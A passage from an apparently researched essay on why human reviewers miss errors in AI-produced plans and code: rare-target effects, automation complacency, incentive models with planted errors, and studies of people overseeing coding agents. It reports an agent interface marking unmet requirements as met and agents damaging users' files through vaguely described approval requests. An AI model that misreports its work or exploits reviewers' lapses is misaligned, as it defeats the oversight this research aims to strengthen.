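| 1% | 1 | 28% | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 6.5% | 0.003% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 63% | 1.5% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 89% | 10.6% | 118 |

If approving a bad plan is as serious an error as rejecting a sound one, and 0.1% of plans are bad, the best policy lets through more than nine in ten of the bad ones. The reviewer is no worse at telling good plans from bad, but sound plans are so common that even a very suspicious-looking plan is probably sound, and rejecting it would usually be a mistake.

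If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that almost exactly offsets the rarity of bad plans, and the reviewer should again stop 89% of them. She would also stop 10.6% of the sound plans. Out of 10,000 plans, ten of them bad, she would stop about nine bad plans and more than 1,000 sound ones.

By assumption, avoiding disasters justifies the delays caused by needless rejections. An organisation may still refuse to accept those delays, because it sees them every day and doesn't see the disasters it avoids. Managers who call a miss unthinkable may also complain about repeated needless rejections. The reviewer will probably respond to the complaints, and her criterion will then reflect the consequences she faces herself.

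A higher d′ makes the choice easier. With a d′ of 3.5 and the other assumptions in the last row unchanged, a reviewer using the best cut-off would stop 96% of the bad plans and 4% of the sound ones, or about 42 sound plans for each bad one stopped. The organisation could also raise the prevalence by planting known bad plans or sorting plans before they reach the reviewer.

People respond to rewards and penalties roughly as the theory predicts. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared and what participants gained or lost by finding or missing it. Detection fell when targets became rarer, but larger rewards for finding them restored it. A model in which people maximise their expected reward predicted the results accurately, provided it allowed for people not valuing rewards in direct proportion to their size. In *Graded prioritisation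 of targets in search*, participants also found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

Fleck and Mitroff's experiment also suggests that people miss more than the theory justifies. For participants who could not correct their answers, the average hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 3.7 at every prevalence. When 2% of images contained a tool, someone with that d′ trying to make as few errors as possible would have found about 80% of the tools. The participants found 69%, even though the instructions stressed not missing any. They made only a handful of false alarms in that block, so the estimate is rough. Hasty key presses could account for the difference, because a miss caused by a wrong key press looks the same in the data as one caused by a strict judgement.

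### When people widen their idea of a target

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues asked people whether each of a series of dots, ranging in colour from blue to purple, was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people became more likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals when they became rare. They called this prevalence-induced concept change.

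The research proposals are the closest of these to plan review, because neither "unethical" nor "bad plan" has a sharp boundary. A reviewer who no longer sees dangerous plans may start to reject plans that are only untidy. Her rejection rate could then stay level while the AI improved, and her employer might take that as a sign that she was still vigilant. Her lower threshold for rejection would help her stop a catastrophic plan that looked borderline, but she would also reject more sound plans.

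Lyu and colleagues, including Levari and Wolfe, investigated why rarity makes people stricter in some experiments and more lenient in others. They used the coloured dots again, and the share from the blue half dropped without warning from 50% in the first 200 trials to 10% in the next 400. When people were told after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue once blue was rare. Without this feedback, they called more dots blue. The results were much the same with shapes that ranged from rounded to bumpy.

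Their explanation is that people respond to what they can keep track of. Without feedback, someone notices that she is saying "blue" less often, may suspect that she has become too strict, and compensates. With feedback, she sees that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, because there are so many more purple dots, and she becomes stricter to avoid them. People who did the feedback condition first stayed strict after the feedback stopped, and in the experiment with shapes they showed no widening at all.

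With feedback, people sometimes failed to call even the bluest dots blue when blue was rare, so a shift in the boundary of "blue" did not explain all the errors. They also answered slightly faster, so Lyu and colleagues suggested that some of these misses came from a change in the quitting threshold.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended the test to visual search. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. When targets were rarer, the 106 people who received feedback after every answer missed a larger share of them and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 people who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search times, but they made more false alarms when targets were rarer. Real threats are much rarer than 20%.

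The broadest evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence of 1–30% with a medium one of 40–60%. Rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average but had no significant effect on sensitivity. Feedback after each answer increased the shift in criterion by almost one standard deviation, but people also became stricter on average without it, as Fleck and Mitroff's participants had. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

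The true effect may be smaller than this average. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Caruso and colleagues also warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. But they found that larger differences in prevalence produced larger changes in the criterion, and few of the experiments tested a prevalence below 1%, so the effect at one bad plan in 10,000 could be more severe than anything in their data.

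A plan reviewer gets lopsided feedback. Almost every time she approves a plan, nothing goes wrong, and she learns that approval was right. When she rejects one, she hears at most that a colleague thought it was fine. This would tend to make her less willing to call a plan bad, as feedback did in the experiments. But she may not learn a plan's outcome for weeks, if at all, and Lyu and colleagues noted that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback were still unknown.

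## Why reliable systems get less scrutiny

A system's good record gives its reviewer another reason to look less closely. Aviation researchers have studied this problem for decades, because cockpit automation rarely fails but pilots still have to notice when it does. To separate the effect of trust from the effect of rare failures, researchers have to change how much people trust the system while keeping the number of failures the same.

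### Watching dials in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied how consistent an automatic system was. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight, steering and managing the fuel by hand while the system monitored a set of dials.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a US Navy report, describes an experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of four dials moved off centre. An automated system usually detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the dial within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the dial and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the system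 was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

For one group, the system's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. In both groups, the system therefore missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, which people had to catch, so the rarity of these faults can't explain a difference between the groups.

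The groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but people with the constant system did worse in every later block. Those with the changeable system were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the others' detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the system off to imitate a complete breakdown. People used to the constant system then improved but still didn't catch up with the other group.

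Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that each similar experience confirms that view. A system that keeps changing gives them less chance to form one. The reliability of the constant system seemed to matter less. The experiment found no difference in performance between participants whose system missed seven faults in every block and those whose system missed two, although these subgroups were small.

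However, participants were very good at detecting failures when watching the dials was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied. So complacency in these experiments depended on people having other tasks. A reviewer with no other duties may avoid it, but an officer who approves plans while running an operation is in much the same position as the participants who had to steer.

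### One failure in half an hour

In a real cockpit, pilots would soon stop trusting a system that missed two faults every ten minutes. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. Among people who were also steering and managing fuel, more noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engine dials noticed it equally well at either time.

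But another group, whose only task was a simple visual watch, also did worse late in the session. Perhaps the dials were complex enough to hold people's attention when they had no other task. If so, full-time plan reviewers might hold up better than radar operators did.

People who had all three flight tasks also noticed the single automation failure less often than they noticed engine faults when they controlled the dials themselves. Automating the job thus made faults harder to catch, even though people were still responsible for watching for them. The decline over the session could reflect growing trust as well as fatigue.

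Bailey and Scerbo (2007) raised the reliability to realistic levels in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The more reliable the system, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it, and at realistic levels their monitoring was severely impaired. Monitoring also got worse as participants gained experience with the system and when the displays were more mentally demanding.

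The Navy experiment seems to conflict with this because the level of reliability made no clear difference, but it tested only 56% and 87.5% reliability, both poor. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to remain a problem at 99% or more. The link between trust and poor monitoring doesn't prove that trust was the cause, since higher reliability also makes failures rarer.

The effect of experience matters most for a reviewer who works with the same AI for months. Her first weeks may be her most careful. An organisation that tests her only when she starts will probably overestimate how well she checks plans a year later.

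### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Evaluating an AI's advice takes more judgement than noticing whether a dial has drifted. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, about $40 on average, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether to interview each applicant based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a numeracy test, so he knew which decisions were correct.

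One group worked without AI. The other groups received recommendations that were correct always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and got feedback on their first 12 applications to help them learn how to use it. The results come from the other 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures in the table are adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

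| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 50% more time on each application than those with the 85% AI. They did not click on reliably more of the applicant's details, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about much the same information. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes the findings as "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed those with the better AI.

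The difference in time is clear, but the difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, and a gap that size would often arise by chance. Recruiters with the worse AI also did better on a second measure, which accounted for their confidence in each decision as well, but chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in 20.

Collins (2024) makes a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right 74% of the time, but they would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. They rejected about 26% of its recommendations, although only about 15% were wrong. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was almost always correct, yet they wrongly overruled it in 15% of cases. Collins also points out that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, so the wording rather than the accuracy may have affected how people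 worked.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend less time on advice from a better system, but weak evidence that they catch fewer of its errors as a result. It measured the share of correct decisions, which falls both when people accept bad recommendations and when they reject good ones.

A reviewer may look less carefully at a reliable AI's plans and still reject too many good ones. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists in which the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but having it did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave too little weight to its predictions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) likewise found that people respond too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overrate their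 own judgement, and that they also put in less effort when the AI is confident.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, describes complacency as based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". But some trust in a reliable system is justified, and a reviewer who checked every plan as if the AI had no track record would waste most of her time.

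Dell'Acqua models the argument, building on earlier theory by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* summarises their concern that an AI with too much authority makes the people around it less motivated. In a simplified version of the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and the effort of a check that always finds the right answer subtracts 0.1, so she should check whenever the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong 12% of the time, she checks everything and makes no mistakes. If an update cuts its error rate to 8%, she stops checking, and 8% of her decisions are wrong.

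The better AI has led to worse decisions, but the reviewer hasn't reasoned incorrectly. She now gains an average of 0.92 per decision with no effort, compared with 0.90 when she checked everything.

She may even accept the AI's answer when she knows that her own would be better. In the model of Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person gains γ from a correct decision, loses β from a wrong one and pays λ in effort to work out the answer herself. She does best to accept the AI's answer if

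chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that she would be right − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a reviewer's gain from a right answer and her loss from a wrong one add up to 10 units, and working out the answer herself takes effort worth 1 unit. If she would be right 95% of the time on her own, she should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 85% of the time. Higher stakes narrow this gap, but only if she bears the gains and losses herself.

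Saved effort can also go into other work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides her effort between doing each project well and completing more projects. If she judges the AI accurately, she puts less effort into each project as the AI improves, and her total output rises. If she overrates it, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range of AI capability, a better AI lowers her output. Underrating the AI is less harmful because her output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

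The flight simulator study suggests that reviewers don't judge the AI accurately. People with the constant system caught fewer faults than people with the changeable one, but they were no better at steering or managing fuel, so the attention they saved had no measurable benefit. A sensible division of attention would also have led people to watch the dials more closely when the system missed seven faults in each block than when it missed two, but those with the worse system did not detect a reliably larger share.

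A clean record is also weaker evidence than it feels. An AI that makes a serious error in one of every 100 plans still has about a 5% chance of producing 300 sound plans in a row, and a run that long may convince a reviewer that the AI doesn't make serious errors. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 sound plans in a row. A reviewer can therefore have good reason to trust the AI's ordinary work long before she can conclude anything about rare disasters.

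Even a reviewer who judges the risk accurately may check too little, because a missed bad plan affects her and her organisation differently. If she spends ten minutes less on each of 1,000 plans, she saves about 167 hours. That is worthwhile if one extra bad plan gets through and wastes a day, but not if the plan destroys a hospital. She saves the same amount of time in either case, and most of the harm falls on other people.

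### What accuracy pay costs

An organisation might try to close that gap by paying reviewers for correct results. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that this gets more expensive as the AI improves, a problem they called the human–AI contracting paradox. A firm may then delay using a better AI, prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures. According to Wharton, any of these choices may be rational even when a person and an AI working together would produce the best results.

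*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the firm must pay more to make effort worthwhile.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI makes an error with probability p, and a person can correct it before submitting the result. She chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which the organisation can't observe. In the simplest case, e is also her chance of catching an AI error, and the effort lowers her utility by e²/2, so each extra unit of effort lowers it by more than the last.

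Suppose that the organisation pays her R for every correct result. The final result is wrong only if the AI makes an error and she misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − e). Her expected gain is therefore

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A small increase in effort raises her expected pay at the rate Rp and her cost at the rate e. She stops where the two are equal, at e = Rp. To get effort e, the organisation must therefore pay

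R = e ÷ p

For plans, this means the pay for each correct result must rise tenfold whenever the AI's error rate falls to a tenth of its previous value. The table shows what happens to 10,000 plans if pay stays at 5 units, and what the organisation would have to pay to keep effort at 0.5.

| AI's error rate (p) | Bad plans from the AI | Effort at pay of 5 | Bad plans that get through at pay of 5 | Pay per correct result for effort of 0.5 |
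|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 5 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.25 | 375 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.05 | 95 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.005 | about 10 | 500 |

With fixed pay, improving the AI from a 20% error rate to 10% makes the final results worse, because the reviewer no longer catches every bad plan. Further improvement makes the results better again, so a deliberately weaker AI would help only over part of the range. In the last row, few bad plans get through, but this is almost entirely because the AI produces so few, since the reviewer would catch only about one in 200.

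Effort of 0.5 costs her only 0.125 units, but at an error rate of 1% the organisation pays 400 times that amount, nearly all of it for plans that would have been sound without her review.

The organisation should want reviewers to make somewhat less effort when errors are rarer, because checking then prevents less harm. But when an error would be catastrophic, the level of effort that is best for the reviewer can be far below the level that is best for the organisation. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is bad and would do 100,000 units of damage. Full effort would prevent an average of 100 units of damage per plan, and the burden on the reviewer would be equivalent to only 0.5 units. But to get full effort, the organisation would have to pay her 1,000 units for every correct result, so it would lose money on a check that is worth making.

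Yin and colleagues' first theorem covers any payment that rises linearly with the number of correct results, for a reviewer who is risk-neutral (she cares only about her average pay). To keep her effort above any fixed minimum, her expected pay must be at least a constant divided by p. Random spot checks don't solve this problem, because a check on an ordinary task usually lands on one that the AI got right, and the reviewer passes without doing any work.

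The second theorem covers people who dislike risk and allows more complicated pay rules, such as a bonus for reaching a target accuracy over a given set of tasks. As long as pay depends only on accuracy, and more correct results never reduce it, the pay needed to sustain effort still grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, but the guaranteed growth is slower. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the theorem's minimum is proportional to the logarithm of 1/p, so it rises by half, instead of tenfold, when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The pay actually needed may be well above that minimum.

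Both theorems assume that the organisation never takes money from the reviewer. If it could fine her for each bad plan that got through, a fine of e/p would produce the same effort as the reward, and she would seldom have to pay it. In the simple case with effort of 0.5, her fines would average 0.25 units per plan, and she would accept the job for a wage of about 0.375 units per plan. But each fine would be 50 units at an error rate of 1%, or her wages for about 133 plans, and 500 units at 0.1%, or her wages for about 1,333 plans.

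Dismissal or prosecution after a disaster works like a large fine, so a reviewer with a career at stake has more reason to check than the theorems imply. But the penalty can't keep growing as disasters get rarer, because she can lose her career only once. If she expects to see no bad plans before she retires, even a severe penalty gives her little reason to spend another hour on today's plan.

### Paying for planted errors

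Yin and colleagues propose making the reward for effort independent of the AI's error rate. The organisation randomly selects a small share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, forces the AI to answer them wrongly, and pays the person a bonus for each one she corrects. In plan review, these would be planted cases.

Let ρ be the share of planted errors and b the bonus. In the simple case, a risk-neutral reviewer's expected gain from the bonus scheme is

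ρbe − e²/2

The reviewer chooses effort e = ρb, which no longer depends on the AI's error rate, p. If 2% of tasks contain planted errors and the bonus is 25, her effort is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. She meets a planted error in 2% of tasks and catches half of them, so the expected bonus is 0.02 × 0.5 × 25 = 0.25 per task, however good the AI becomes. Under accuracy pay, the corresponding figure is 50 when the AI's error rate is 1% and 500 when it is 0.1%.

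The same conclusion holds in the more general theorem, which allows for other assumptions about how burdensome effort is and how often errors are detected, and for people who dislike risk. A reviewer's effort depends on how often the organisation plants errors, how much she values the bonus and how much extra care improves her chance of catching an error, but not on the quality of the AI.

Planted errors also take work to produce and verify. If each takes k units of work, a 2% rate adds 0.02k units per task, or 0.2 units if k is 10. A wrong label on a photograph takes little work to produce, but a false military plan good enough to deceive an experienced officer might take many times longer to write than to review. Producing the errors could then become the largest part of the total work.

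In the model, the organisation could save on that work by planting fewer errors and paying more for each one caught. One planted error in 1,000 tasks with a bonus of 500 would produce the same effort, for the same 0.25 in expected bonuses. But the model leaves out an effect seen in search experiments, where participants became worse at noticing things when they were rare. Real reviewers would probably miss a larger share of the planted errors at the lower rate, whatever the bonus.

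The result also assumes that the reviewer cannot recognise a planted error before she decides how hard to work. If she can, she will collect every bonus by working only on the planted tasks, and the scheme gives her no reason to examine the rest. Knowing only what type of error to expect would also be harmful. If all the planted errors were wrong fuel figures, checking fuel figures would be the most profitable way to review, and a plan that endangered civilians might get no more attention than before.

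In this model, she also works only for pay and knows the rates of both planted errors and the AI's own errors. Many real reviewers care about the harm a bad plan would do, or take pride in careful work, so an organisation may get useful effort without a bonus. But the wartime radar operators had a strong motive of this kind and still missed submarines, so good motives don't remove the other causes of misses. Paying reviewers to catch planted errors removes only one cause, the lack of reward for effort.

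The model leaves out a problem with plan approval. Yin and colleagues have data labelling in mind, where a person earns the bonus only by giving the right answer. A reviewer who only approves or rejects plans could collect every bonus by rejecting all of them. In the example above, she would earn 0.5 per plan this way without effort, compared with 0.125 for honest work after subtracting her effort. To make honest work pay better, the organisation would need to deduct about 0.4 for each sound plan she rejects, or require her to say what is wrong with each plan she rejects.

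Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but with simulated people whose behavior matched the model's assumptions. Holstein and colleagues tried a different bonus on 180 real participants, who sorted 30 blurred or distorted images into categories with an AI's advice. The baseline group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. A second group earned £0.03 for each correct answer, plus another £0.03 if they had chosen to solve that image themselves. A third group's bonus was £0.06, but it applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence.

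The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved results. The flat bonus led people to pursue the extra payment at the expense of accuracy, although the most anyone could earn was £1.80 in all three groups. Reviewers therefore respond to pay for independent work, but how they respond depends on the exact terms. The targeted bonus used the AI's confidence to determine when to pay extra for human effort, so it would have paid nothing extra for checking a wrong answer given with high confidence.

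## What people catch when they review AI work

Code is good for measuring how well people catch convincing errors in AI work, because researchers can establish whether the code is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent. Each completed six short tasks, such as totalling members' charges or building a waiting list for a class.

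The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could hand in their code only once it passed automatic checks. The correct code passed straight away. The code with the visible failure did not pass, and a comment explained the problem. The code with the silent defect passed even though it broke one of the stated requirements. In the billing task, for instance, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the member's total. Participants had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

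Of these, the silent defect is most like a plausible bad plan. A plan with an impossible timetable is more like code that fails its checks, since software can flag it before anyone reads it. But a plan can reach the reviewer complete, consistent and free of warnings, and still conflict with what the commander wanted. The reviewer will discover that conflict only by comparing the two herself.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and one participant began to suspect a trap. The first-round figure is therefore the better guide to how reviewers perform when they haven't just learned that they missed something.

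Detection rose with programming skill. The six beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Detection varied even more between defects. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. Any overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose.

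### Where the checking went wrong

Most participants who missed a silent defect had done some checking of their own.

| Silent-defect tasks in which participants... | First round (of 36) | Second round (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
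| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants ran only generic checks, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Repeating an example that contains no refund cannot expose an error about refunds. In five other tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Participants were no more likely to check in the second round than in the first, but they recognised more of the defects.

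Participants spent about 62% of their time without typing when they resolved a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. A manager looking at an activity log could easily mistake this time spent reading and thinking about the code for idleness. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart measures, but neither reliably distinguished careful reviews from poor ones.

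Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so requiring every reviewer to spend 11 minutes might help less than one would expect from these averages, especially if reviewers use the extra time to repeat a generic check.

### The gap between confidence and detection

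Participants rarely sensed that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.12 when the defect remained and 4.30 when they had resolved it.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. An organisation could ask a reviewer which plans she checked least, but it shouldn't use these ratings to compare reviewers.

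Confidence was just as poor a guide in a larger experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). In it, 86 programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong. Participants correctly judged 74% of the right ones but only 49% of the wrong ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If flagging a wrong assertion counts as a hit, the hit rate was 49% and the false-alarm rate was 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. The programmers were poor at telling wrong assertions from right ones, and they leaned towards approval even though half the assertions were wrong.

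Most of the assertions came with an explanatory comment, but the comments brought no overall improvement. People were less accurate when the comment was inaccurate or incomplete than when it was accurate, yet these flawed comments raised their confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment.

A better display may have a similar side effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 employees of a large technology firm on answers from a web-search agent. Half the answers were wrong, and participants spent about four minutes on each. They judged 73% correctly with the agent's ordinary action log, and 77% with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence.

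The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Participants' average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, which was higher than when they caught one. The interface put a green tick beside every requirement the agent judged it had met, including those it had not, and the researchers suspect these ticks contributed to the rise. With only 12 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

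### A short-lived return of attention

A visible failure may make people check more carefully, but perhaps only on the next task. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came between the failure and the defect.

Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more detection would have doubled the rate. The two groups total 13 detections, but the study's 40% rate for all silent defects after a visible failure implies 14. Overall, participants were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure than before one in the same round. The result justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to use for scheduling reviews.

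### Misses when errors are common

Two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a defect, and half of the code that passed its checks at the first attempt was still wrong. Rarity therefore can't explain why participants left 43 of 71 silent defects in place. The agent also gave them little reason to trust it, since it failed visibly in every round. Detection was only 39% because the defects were hard to see and the checking was often shallow. It could fall further if defects were rare.

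The study does not measure the low-prevalence effect, because one task in three always had a silent defect and no condition had rarer defects for comparison. It also gives no false-alarm rate, because someone who wrongly suspected correct code could examine it, find nothing and hand it in. Without that rate, we can't tell whether participants lacked sensitivity or had a strict criterion.

A reviewer who rarely sees a bad plan might do worse than these participants. But a bad plan may matter far more to her than a bug in a practice task. One participant, who felt the tasks were low-stakes, said they would check more if the stakes were high.

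Reviewers outside programming also miss many common errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They rarely changed their own ratings even when they disagreed with the AI, so noticing an error did not always lead them to act.

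Seeing the AI's verdict can make reviewers less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of AI help. Help that included the AI's judgement was the most useful when that judgement was right and the most harmful when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence the AI had found raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on claims the AI judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who saw it adopted it more often than not.

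### What happens to approval over months

Experiments last about an hour, but records from real work show how reviewers change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They made 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
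|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Most of the remaining reviews contained only comments. Approval rose with the reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, and the typical size of the changes stayed about the same. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone.

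The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The wait includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences. The fall in comments only weakly supports this, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change. The agents also received updates during the period, and the study did not measure code quality. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more and comment less.

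Approval rates for individual actions are much higher. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and the company's later figure was the 97% mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

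Repeated approval could reflect justified trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make such decisions, warns that it may instead come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

Some of these approvals have led to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often users approve harmful actions. They do show that a careful reader can approve one when the request omits the action's consequences, as a short summary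 of a long plan might.

### Changing how often the AI is wrong

To isolate the effect of rarity, an experiment has to vary the AI's error rate and measure what people catch. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied the error rate but measured people's willingness to use the AI rather than what they caught. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded.

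Average bids fell by $0.06, from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool had succeeded for participants as often as in the examples, its expected value would have fallen by $0.20, from $0.45 to $0.25. People noticed the error rate but responded weakly to it. However, the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people caught its errors, and the lowest error rate was 10%.

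Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, approached the question with a model of how long a reviewer should check. Suppose that a draft contains an error with probability q, and that an error takes κ minutes to find on average. If the reviewer checks for V minutes, she misses an existing error with probability e^(−V/κ). An error she finds takes R minutes to repair, while one that escapes costs c minutes later on. Her expected cost is

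V + q × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R + q × e^(−V/κ) × c

An extra minute of checking costs one minute and saves q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) ÷ κ. She should stop when the two are equal, which gives

q × e^(−V/κ) = κ ÷ (c − R)

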